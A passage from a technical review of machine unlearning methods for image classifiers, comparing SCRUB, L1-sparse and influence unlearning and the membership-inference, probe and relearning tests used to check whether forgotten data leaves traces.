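For SCRUB, the likely reason is that these photographs resemble many retained ones. The forget term pushes the network away from its answers on typical photographs, which rely on the same features as its answers on the retain set. This is consistent with Tang and Khanna's measure of how much forgotten and retained photographs of the same class overlap inside the original network. The overlap score was 51.2 for the strongly memorised set and 59.6 for the weakly memorised one. An unusual photograph shares fewer features with the rest, so SCRUB can change the network's answer on it with less harm to the answers on retained photographs.

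L1-sparse unlearning doesn't use the forget set, so this explanation can't apply to it. Its penalty damages the model generally, whichever photographs the user wants to forget. On the other two sets, where forgetting is necessary, some of that damage improves its score. A sharpness-aware optimiser raised its scores on all three sets, to 66.9%, 75.6% and 59.0%, but did not change their order.

The original network's training also affected the results. When Tang and Khanna trained the network with one version of the sharpness-aware optimiser and then ran SCRUB with the ordinary optimiser, the score on the weakly memorised set rose from 12.7% to 58.5%. Two other versions gave only 10.8% and 17.4%, so a flatter starting point does not reliably improve the score.

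They did not test influence unlearning. Li and colleagues offer a relevant theory that defines an example's memorisation as the size of its influence estimate, or roughly the length of its gradient. By this definition, the photographs a network has memorised most strongly are those it classifies with low confidence. Feldman and Zhang's definition can give the opposite answer. If a network classifies an odd photograph correctly only because it was trained on that photograph, and now gives the label a probability of 99.9%, the photograph's memorisation score is close to one but its gradient is close to zero.

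Influence unlearning relies on the gradient, so it would do little to unlearn that photograph. Feldman and Zhang's definition is more useful here because it compares networks trained with and without the example, and unlearning is meant to imitate training without it.

Li and colleagues' broader point still holds. A method that treats all forgotten photographs alike can forget some too much and others too little, and the average forget error won't show this. If a method makes the model misclassify 5% of the easy photographs, which it should still get right, and leaves the hard ones memorised, its forget error on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 could almost exactly match the retrained model's. Reporting the forget error separately for strongly and weakly memorised examples would reveal the problem.

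### Narrow and wide networks

*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* tests SCRUB, L1-sparse unlearning and three other methods on networks of different widths. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, it uses 21 widths, up to the standard width. The forget sets contain between 200 and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. The study calls a network overparameterised if its training error is below 0.1% and underparameterised if it is above 10%.

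Settings that suit the standard width could fail on a narrow network, so the study tunes each method again for every width by minimising

(1 − λ) · (unlearning score) + λ · (increase in validation error),

where λ sets how much accuracy matters. For privacy, the unlearning score is the difference between the average loss on the forget set and on validation photographs of the same classes. For removing a bias, it is minus the forget error, so that a higher error is better. The whole study took 64,656 unlearning runs.

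Unlearning usually worked best on the wide networks. Before unlearning, they were more exposed to membership attacks because they had memorised their training data, but the methods could greatly reduce this exposure with an acceptable loss of test accuracy. The narrow networks sometimes had good privacy scores after unlearning, but mainly because their scores were already good. They had never fitted the forget set closely, so there was little to remove. A narrow network's score after unlearning is therefore hard to interpret without its score from before.

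L1-sparse unlearning failed to remove biases from the wide networks, which had memorized the biased labels. The narrow networks had only partly learned those labels. L1-sparse unlearning doesn't use the forget set, so it can't target the memorized answers. SCRUB, which uses the forget set, did not have this weakness.

To see why width helps, the study compares each network's answers before and after unlearning on 300 flat slices through the space of possible images. Each slice passes through three training photographs, one of them forgotten, and is sampled at 2,500 points. In wide networks, unlearning changed more of the answers near forgotten photographs and fewer of those far away than in narrow ones. This supports the idea that spare weights let a network change a few answers without disturbing the rest.

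The comparison favours wide networks in one respect, because they start with a serious privacy problem and so have more room to improve. It also doesn't show whether networks wider than the standard ones would do even better.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Jia and colleagues ran class-wise forgetting on CIFAR-10 with three ResNets and a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that combines nearby patches first. The first two columns give the forget error (in per cent), and the last compares test accuracy with retraining (in percentage points):

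| Network | Fine-tuning | L1-sparse unlearning | Test accuracy lost by L1-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s (small) | 83.1 | 98.6 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 22.5 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.8 | 96.5 | 1.4 |
| Swin Transformer | 8.6 | 98.8 | −0.1 |

L1-sparse unlearning worked about equally well on all four models, and it didn't reduce the transformer's test accuracy. The results of fine-tuning varied enormously. It worked best on the smallest network, perhaps because a network with few spare weights has to reuse the ones it used to recognise the forgotten class. But fine-tuning also made ResNet-50 forget more than the smaller ResNet-18, so size can't be the whole explanation.

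For random forgetting, *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* found that every approximate method it tested ended up further from retraining with a Swin Transformer on Tiny ImageNet than with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that transformers are more challenging, but the two experiments used different datasets as well as different networks. With 1% of the data removed, the retrained transformer got 38.5% of the forgotten images wrong, compared with 5.8% for the retrained ResNet. Before any unlearning, the original model's average gap from retraining was 19.2 points for the transformer and 3.9 for the ResNet. A much larger generalisation gap could explain the difference even if transformers are not inherently harder to unlearn.

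In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, ViT had much less to forget than the convolutional VGG-16, which supports this reading. ViT generalised well, so its retrained version misclassified only 9.2% of the forgotten photographs, compared with 41.3% for VGG-16.

SCRUB failed unusually on the ViT by lowering the forget error from 1.8% to 0.8%, which made the network more accurate on the photographs it was supposed to forget. Test accuracy also rose, from 89.0% to 91.0%. Evidently the retain epochs were improving the network overall, and the forget epochs were too weak to counter this. Batch normalisation is one of the things that can make a student differ from its teacher at the start of SCRUB, and transformers usually don't have it. But SCRUB also did very little on ResNet-50, which does, so a low learning rate or too few forget updates is the simpler explanation.

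### What to expect, and how it shows in the scores

| Condition | Method | Expected failure | Sign in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generalisation gap, random forget set | All three | General damage passes for forgetting | Forget error near the target, but retain error has risen too |
| Large generalisation gap, training data memorised | Influence unlearning | Gradients are too small to guide the update | Forget and retain errors almost equal; average gap close to the original model's |
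| Large generalisation gap, weak penalty or low learning rate | L1-sparse | Memorised answers survive | Forget error far below test error; test accuracy unchanged |
| One class out of hundreds | Influence unlearning | The update falls short | Forget error well below 100% |
| Whole class that fine-tuning already forgets | L1-sparse | The penalty does needless damage | Forget error of 100%, but lower test accuracy than fine-tuning |
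| Common class | Influence unlearning, L1-sparse | The change is too large, or too little data remains for repairs | Incomplete forgetting, or low accuracy on the other classes |
| Rare class | SCRUB | Too few forget updates | Good accuracy on the other classes, but a forget error below 100% |
| Weakly memorised forget set | SCRUB, L1-sparse | Features shared with retained data suffer, or the penalty damages the whole network | Retain and test accuracy fall sharply |
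| Narrow network that never fitted its data | SCRUB, L1-sparse | Little to remove | Good privacy score, but the original model's is nearly as good |
| Biased labels memorised by a wide network | L1-sparse | The biased answers survive | Low forget error where a high one is wanted |
| Pretrained network with a short fine-tuning stage | All three | Unlearning saves little or no time | Run time close to retraining, or longer |

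## Testing whether information about the forgotten data remains

An unlearned network can match the retrained model's error on the forget set and still respond differently to individual photographs, because the error rate is an average and doesn't measure the network's confidence. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Naderloui and colleagues, SCRUB and a version of gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning both had forget accuracy about 7.5 points away from the retrained model's. An attacker who accepted one false alarm per hundred photographs could identify 8.5% of the targeted photographs after SCRUB, but 22.8% after the gradient ascent method.

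Stronger tests use more information. They compare each photograph with its own reference values, examine the features inside the network, or check whether the forgotten knowledge can be recovered.

### One threshold for every photograph

The attack behind MIA-efficacy learns from retained and test photographs how much confidence is typical of training data, then applies the same rule to the whole forget set. Suppose the rule is a threshold of 0.9 and the forget set has two photographs, with these confidences in the correct label:

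| Photograph | After retraining | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Both networks classify both photographs correctly, and for each network the attack labels one of the two photographs as never trained on. The unlearned network therefore has the same forget error and MIA-efficacy as the retrained one. But it still retains information about the hard photograph, and its confidence on the easy one is too low. These two mistakes cancel out in the average.

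The attack also learns from the wrong comparison, since someone looking for deleted data wants to separate forgotten photographs from ones the network never trained on. Xiao and colleagues found that the accuracy of such attacks can change greatly with small changes in the balance of the attack's training data.

### Attacking loss, entropy and confidence

An attacker can also choose which property of the answers to examine. Lee, Shin and colleagues, in *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*, a 2026 paper in the proceedings of a privacy symposium, argue that many methods hide the traces in one property and leave them in others. They ran three attacks, based on the loss, the confidence in the correct label, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. For ResNet-18 and a random tenth of CIFAR-10,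 the results were (in per cent):

| Score | Fine-tuning | SCRUB+R | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack: accuracy | 66.0 | 55.6 | 49.3 |
| Entropy attack: share labelled as training data | 91.5 | 69.0 | 61.6 |
| Confidence attack: share labelled as unseen | 2.1 | 19.6 | 37.4 |
| Forget error | 0.0 | 8.1 | 17.7 |

The paper describes its attack scores as the share of the forget set labelled as training data, but the scores for the confidence-based attack must be the share not labelled as training data. The fine-tuned model still classified every forgotten photograph correctly and scored only 2.1%, while the model retrained without a whole class scored 100%.

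Lee and colleagues suspect that methods do best against the attack their inventors used, which for SCRUB+R is the loss attack. SCRUB+R's raw gap to retraining is smallest on that attack, at 6.4 points, compared with 7.4 for entropy and 17.8 for confidence. But the three scores have different ranges, so the raw gaps can't be compared directly. Fine-tuning forgot nothing here, so its scores can serve as a baseline. Measured from that baseline, SCRUB+R did best on entropy, closing 75% of the gap to retraining, compared with 62% on loss and 50% on confidence. It also closed less than half the gap in forget error, so the simplest explanation is that it hadn't forgotten enough.

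When forgetting a whole CIFAR-10 class, SCRUB+R came within five points of retraining on all three attacks. With VGG-16 on SVHN, its forget accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 32 points over three runs, so at least one run must have badly damaged the network.

These comparisons come from a paper that proposes a rival method, WIG, which resets some of the weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set. WIG had an average gap of 3.2 points on the task in the table, compared with 10.3 for SCRUB+R. Lee and colleagues tuned SCRUB's batch sizes and forget epochs but fixed its learning rate at 0.0005. They searched over several learning rates for most other methods.

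Two of their other tests used plain SCRUB and gave mixed results. In one, they added faint noise to training photographs and checked whether the network's gradients still lined up with that noise after unlearning. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this check identified 2.93% of the photographs after fine-tuning but only 1.02% after SCRUB, about what guessing would give.

The other was the test with swapped labels in two CIFAR-10 classes. On clean test photographs, SCRUB's ResNet-18 confused the two classes 31 times, the same as the retrained model. On the mislabelled training photographs, judged by their true labels, it confused them 140 times and the retrained model 52 times. So SCRUB had corrected the network's predictions on new photographs but left some information about the wrong labels. The gap on the mislabelled photographs was much larger with VGG-16, where SCRUB's model confused the classes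 493 times and the retrained model 42 times.

### A separate comparison for each photograph

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, replaces the common threshold with a comparison tailored to each photograph. Carlini and colleagues devised it for ordinary trained networks. Hayes and colleagues adapted it to unlearning as U-LiRA, which works roughly like this:

1. Train many "shadow models" on data like the target network's, including a given photograph in some and leaving it out of others.
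2. Run the unlearning method on the models that trained on the photograph, with the photograph in the forget set. The other models serve as retrained ones.
3. Record each model's confidence p in the correct label as log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
4. Fit one distribution to the values from the unlearned models and another to those from the retrained models.
5. Query the real unlearned network and calculate how much more likely its answer is under the first distribution than under the second.

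Take the hard photograph from the example above. Suppose the values have a mean of 3 in models that forgot it and a mean of 1 in models that never trained on it, both with a standard deviation of 1. These means correspond to confidences of about 0.95 and 0.73. If the target network gives the photograph a confidence of 0.93, its value is 2.6, and the likelihood ratio is

exp(−(2.6 − 3)² / 2) / exp(−(2.6 − 1)² / 2) = 0.923 / 0.278 ≈ 3.3.

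If both histories were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 77% chance that the network trained on the photograph and then forgot it.

The best rule for this photograph is to guess "forgotten" whenever the value is above 2, which is right 84% of the time. For the easy photograph the two means are swapped, so the attacker guesses "forgotten" when the value is below 2 and is again right 84% of the time. A single threshold for both photographs would be right only 50% of the time wherever the attacker put it, because the forgotten and never-trained values have the same distribution when pooled across the two photographs.

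Accuracy can also hide serious leaks. An attack that exposes 5% of the forgotten photographs completely and guesses about the rest has an accuracy of 52.5%, which looks harmless. Researchers also report the share of forgotten photographs that an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others. This attack would identify about 6%, compared with 1% for guessing. For the hard photograph above, the figure is 37%.

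### RULI: separate tests for privacy and efficacy

Naderloui and colleagues set out to fix a weakness in U-LiRA. Unlearning changes a network's outputs for all photographs, including ones it never trained on. Suppose unlearning lowers the typical value for never-trained photographs from 3 to 1, and forgotten photographs also end up at 1. An attacker who sees only the unlearned network can't tell the two groups apart. But U-LiRA takes its reference values from retrained models, where the typical value for never-trained photographs is still 3, so it would tend to label both groups as forgotten.

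RULI, their framework, therefore uses two likelihood ratios. Its privacy test compares forgotten photographs with photographs the network never trained on, after the same kind of unlearning run in both cases, which is the situation a real attacker faces. Its efficacy test compares the unlearned network's answers on forgotten photographs with those of networks that never trained on them and went through no unlearning. In the example, the privacy test would be right 50% of the time and the efficacy test 84%.

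Efficacy is a demanding measure of how well a method imitates retraining, but a poor score doesn't prove that information remains, because it can also mean that unlearning damaged the network.

Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 shadow models, in which each target photograph spent about a third of its time forgotten, a third retained and a third left out. They estimated the distributions without assuming that they were normal. They also chose their targets. An ordinary LiRA attack first identified "vulnerable" photographs, which a network memorises strongly, and "protected" ones, which it hardly memorises. Their privacy test gave these results (in per cent, with "found" meaning the share identified at a 1% false-alarm rate):

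| Data and target photographs | SCRUB: accuracy | SCRUB: found | L1-sparse: accuracy | L1-sparse: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 51.8 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random from one class | 57.0 | 1.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, vulnerable only | 54.5 | 5.0 | 50.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, vulnerable, forgotten with protected ones | 68.3 | 8.5 | 53.4 | 1.9 |
| TinyImageNet, random | 57.0 | 6.0 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
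| TinyImageNet, vulnerable only | 61.5 | 11.7 | 56.0 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, vulnerable, forgotten with random ones | 63.6 | 10.9 | 57.0 | 6.3 |

The CIFAR-10 rows use a ResNet and come from single runs. The TinyImageNet rows use a pretrained Swin Transformer, with 250 forgotten and 250 never-trained targets. A 1% false-alarm rate is then only two or three photographs, so small differences in the "found" columns are mostly noise.

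On CIFAR-10, SCRUB leaked much more about vulnerable photographs when it forgot them together with protected ones, as real deletion requests will often require. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the gradient over a mixed batch makes it too weak to erase the strongly memorised photographs, but they leave this for later work.

The choice of photographs affected the results more than the choice of test. Averaged over ten runs, U-LiRA found 1.1% of SCRUB's targets when they were random photographs from one class. Switching to RULI's test raised this to 1.7%, switching to vulnerable targets raised it to 8.6%, and making both changes raised it to 11.8%.

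L1-sparse unlearning, in the version that prunes first, leaked the least. In the same ten-run experiment, the privacy attack found only 1.4% of the vulnerable targets and had an accuracy of 54.4%. The efficacy test, however, was 81.1% accurate, compared with 67.4% for SCRUB. L1-sparse therefore hid the forgotten photographs fairly well but matched retraining less closely than SCRUB did.

Its privacy came partly from forgetting unusual photographs in general, including ones it was supposed to keep. On CIFAR-100, it classified 50.5% of the vulnerable retained photographs correctly, compared with 83.7% for SCRUB and 99% for the retrained model. SCRUB had the same problem on CIFAR-10, where it classified 70.1% correctly, compared with 96.2% for the retrained model.

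On TinyImageNet, the efficacy test was right at least 66% of the time for L1-sparse and 71% for SCRUB. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model classified 35.8% of the forgotten photographs correctly, compared with 51% for L1-sparse and 61.5% for SCRUB, so both methods left some information about those photographs in the model. Across the four methods tested on CIFAR-100, RULI's privacy attack found on average 9.4 times as many vulnerable photographs as an attack that used a common rule.

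Such tests take a lot of computation. For 1,200 target photographs, Naderloui and colleagues report that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much as training one shadow model, and RULI 36 times as much. The RULI figure appears to cover 30 shadow models, so the 90 in their main experiments would take about three times as much. The attacker also has to know the training and unlearning procedures and have similar data. The tests are therefore good ones for a developer to run, but it is a strong assumption that an outsider could run them.

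### What the features still encode

All the attacks so far use the network's answers, which can't reveal everything inside it. The last layer of a ResNet-18 turns 512 features into one score per class. With ten classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) use this fact in *Erased, but Not Gone* to prove that two networks can give identical answers on all the data while their features differ on the forget set.

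In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) restricted SCRUB to updating only the network's last layer, which left every feature exactly as it was before unlearning. The network's accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to 0%, and its accuracy on the other classes was 93.1%, slightly higher than with full SCRUB.

A linear probe tests for such leftovers. The researcher freezes the features, trains a new last layer on all the data, including the forgotten classes with their true labels, and measures how well it recognises those classes. Gao and colleagues used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 for TinyImageNet. After ordinary full-network SCRUB, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes was (in per cent):

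| Data | Classes forgotten | Original model | Retrained model | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.0 | 67.3 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 56.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 56.9 |

The probe reached 75% on SCRUB, far above SCRUB's own accuracy of 0% to 5.5% on these classes, but it reached 77% on the retrained model, which never trained on the class. Features learned to tell dogs, deer and horses apart also work for cats. With one class forgotten, probe accuracy was lower for SCRUB than for the retrained model on both CIFAR data sets, so the probe gives no evidence there that SCRUB kept extra information about the forgotten class.

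The evidence is stronger when the network forgets several classes. The retrained model then has fewer related classes to learn from, so its features suit the missing classes less well, while SCRUB's features change less. SCRUB scored 11 points higher than the retrained model after forgetting three CIFAR-10 classes and almost 27 points higher after forgetting 20 TinyImageNet classes.

Gao and colleagues also propose modifying existing methods by tying each class's last-layer weights to the average features of that class. With this change, SCRUB's probe accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class fell to 60.7%, well below the retrained model's. But the network's own output layer classified 33.8% of the forgotten class correctly, while the retrained model gets none right. Removing more information from the features than retraining does can help suppress a capability, but it doesn't imitate retraining more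 closely.

Yong and colleagues trained ten retrained networks, which shows how much retrained features differ by chance. They compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of X and Y are two networks' features for the same photographs, then

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

XXᵀ contains the similarity between a network's representations of each pair of photographs, so CKA is close to 1 when two networks represent the same pairs as similar. For a forgotten CIFAR-10 class, another retrained network had an average CKA of 0.80 with the ten retrained networks. The original model's average was 0.58 and SCRUB's was only 0.52.

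SCRUB ended up further from retraining than the original model was, and a leftover from the original would not explain that. More probably, SCRUB rearranged the features in its own way. On average, it moved the forgotten class's features in almost the same direction as retraining did, but it moved the retained photographs' features partly in the opposite direction. Yong and colleagues weighted the term that keeps the student close to the teacher at only 0.001, which may have left the features freer to drift.

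A linear probe on the same SCRUB network correctly classified 46.0% of examples from the forgotten class, close to the 45.1% for a retrained network and far below the 98.2% for the original. Although CKA had shown a difference between the SCRUB and retrained networks, the probe gave no evidence that the SCRUB network retained extra information about the class.

The two studies also report different scores for the retrained model, 45% on one probe and 77% on the other, with the same type of network and data. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten epochs at a low learning rate and started their networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. Probe scores are therefore comparable only within a study.

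### Bringing a forgotten class back

A relearning test makes a small change to the unlearned network and checks whether the forgotten class returns. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, do this without any real photographs. They need the network's weights and the name of the forgotten class, and proceed as follows:

1. Draw random feature vectors from a normal distribution and let the last layer assign each to a class.
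2. For each retained class, keep the vectors with the highest confidence under their assigned label.
3. Take the vectors with the lowest confidence, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Retrain only the last layer on these vectors, then test it on real photographs.

To a good approximation, a training step on the relabelled vectors raises the forgotten class's score on its real photographs, relative to the other classes, if the average of the vectors has a positive inner product with the average features of that class. The vectors therefore don't have to look like the features of real photographs.

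For comparison, they also ran an attack by Ha and colleagues that uses five real photographs of the forgotten class to rebuild its last-layer weights. With ResNet-18, the average test accuracy on one forgotten class was (in per cent):

| Network and stage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, before relearning | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SCRUB, no real photographs | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
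| Retrained model, no real photographs | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| SCRUB, five real photographs | 1.4 | 47.2 | 59.2 |
| Retrained model, five real photographs | 10.5 | 39.6 | 4.2 |

(The paper's caption gives the middle of three figures as a second maximum, but it is evidently the average over the ten classes tested.)

On CIFAR-100, SCRUB's accuracy on the class rose from 1% to 75%, close to the original model's 79.6%. A model retrained without the forgotten data would have regained almost 47 of those points, so the other 28 are the evidence that SCRUB left some information behind. The paper's headline score does not show this difference because it covers only the class that was easiest to relearn, where SCRUB scored 0.89 and the retrained model 0.86.

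Even the 28 points may depend on the settings. Before relearning, these SCRUB networks had only 71.1% accuracy on the other CIFAR-100 classes, compared with 80.2% for the retrained networks, so SCRUB had not run well. When Dehghani and colleagues used SCRUB to forget five or ten classes, accuracy on the remaining classes stayed at about 80%, and relearning without real photographs recovered nothing. However, it also recovered nothing from the retrained models, and they consider this version of their test more fragile.

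On TinyImageNet, SCRUB would have passed the relearning test that uses no real photographs. But after relearning from five real photographs, the SCRUB model recognized 59% of the forgotten class, compared with 4% for the retrained model. A failed attempt at relearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Yong and colleagues instead measured how quickly networks relearn a forgotten CIFAR-10 class. They fine-tuned networks on five photographs of the class and counted the epochs until test accuracy on it reached 90%. Seven of ten retrained models reached that level, after 44 to 48 epochs. SCRUB took only four or five, but its accuracy on all other classes was then 0%. The network was labeling every image as the forgotten class, which requires no memory of that class. Selective synaptic dampening is a more convincing case of remaining knowledge, since it took 25 to 35 epochs,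 fewer than the retrained models, and kept about 80% accuracy on the other classes.

None of these three studies tests L1-sparse unlearning. The closest method they include is plain fine-tuning, which uses the same data. In Dehghani and colleagues' test without real photographs, plain fine-tuning recovered no more than the retrained model on any data set, but with five photographs on TinyImageNet, it recovered 47.6%. The L1 penalty also changes the features, so L1-sparse unlearning could recover more or less than plain fine-tuning.

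### When do hidden traces matter?

When a company removes a class so that the network stops predicting it, the company may care only about the network's outputs. If outsiders can query the network but don't have its weights, they can't train a probe on its features or replace its last layer. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests remain useful in such cases, and present their own as a way to diagnose failures that output tests miss.

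The retrained model's high probe scores are another reason for caution. Gao and colleagues attribute them to transfer, meaning that features learned for some classes are also useful for others. Requiring that a probe find nothing would therefore set a stricter standard than retraining can meet, and might require damaging features that the retained classes need. A score is a warning sign if it is higher than the retrained model's.

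Probes and relearning also measure knowledge of a class, whereas a deletion request usually concerns particular photographs. Dehghani and colleagues say explicitly that recovering a class doesn't show that the network memorised its training examples. The choice of test should therefore follow from the reason for unlearning:

| Aim | Suitable test | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a person's data from a network that outsiders can only query | RULI's privacy test, including strongly memorised examples | Accuracy near 50%; about 1% found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
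| Imitate retraining as closely as possible | RULI's efficacy test; CKA against several retrained models | Efficacy near 50%; CKA within the range of retrained models |
| Remove a class from a network whose weights will be public | Linear probe and several relearning tests | No more recovery than in retrained models |
| Repair wrong labels | Mix-ups on clean test data and on the mislabelled examples | As few as after retraining, or fewer |
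| Stop biased answers | Errors on the biased labels, repeated after any later fine-tuning | The biased answers stay rare |

The relearning tests also matter to a company that plans to keep training the network, since ordinary updates might restore the information it removed.

### Influence unlearning under attack

Influence unlearning is missing from RULI's experiments and from all three studies of features and relearning. Lee and colleagues also report U-LiRA results, but not for any of the three baselines. They do test influence unlearning with simpler attacks, on a ResNet-18 with 95% of its weights pruned.

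After forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the network still classified 99.3% of the forgotten photographs correctly, compared with 93.8% for the retrained model. The entropy attack labelled 96.1% of them as training data, compared with 84.1% after retraining. Although this attack is weak, the result is informative because a stronger attack could only find more information about the forgotten data. After forgetting a whole class, the network still classified 10.6% of that class's images correctly.

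The failure may be partly due to tuning. Lee and colleagues tried only three step sizes, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but the estimated scale of the inverse Hessian can be off by much more than a factor of ten. After random forgetting, accuracy on the retained data was still 99.4%, which suggests the update was too small.

RULI's vulnerable photographs would probably be a hard test for influence unlearning, because their gradients can be close to zero. A test of this should fix the step size in advance and use it for every shadow model. If the step size were tuned separately for each model, the reference distributions would come from a different procedure than the one under attack.
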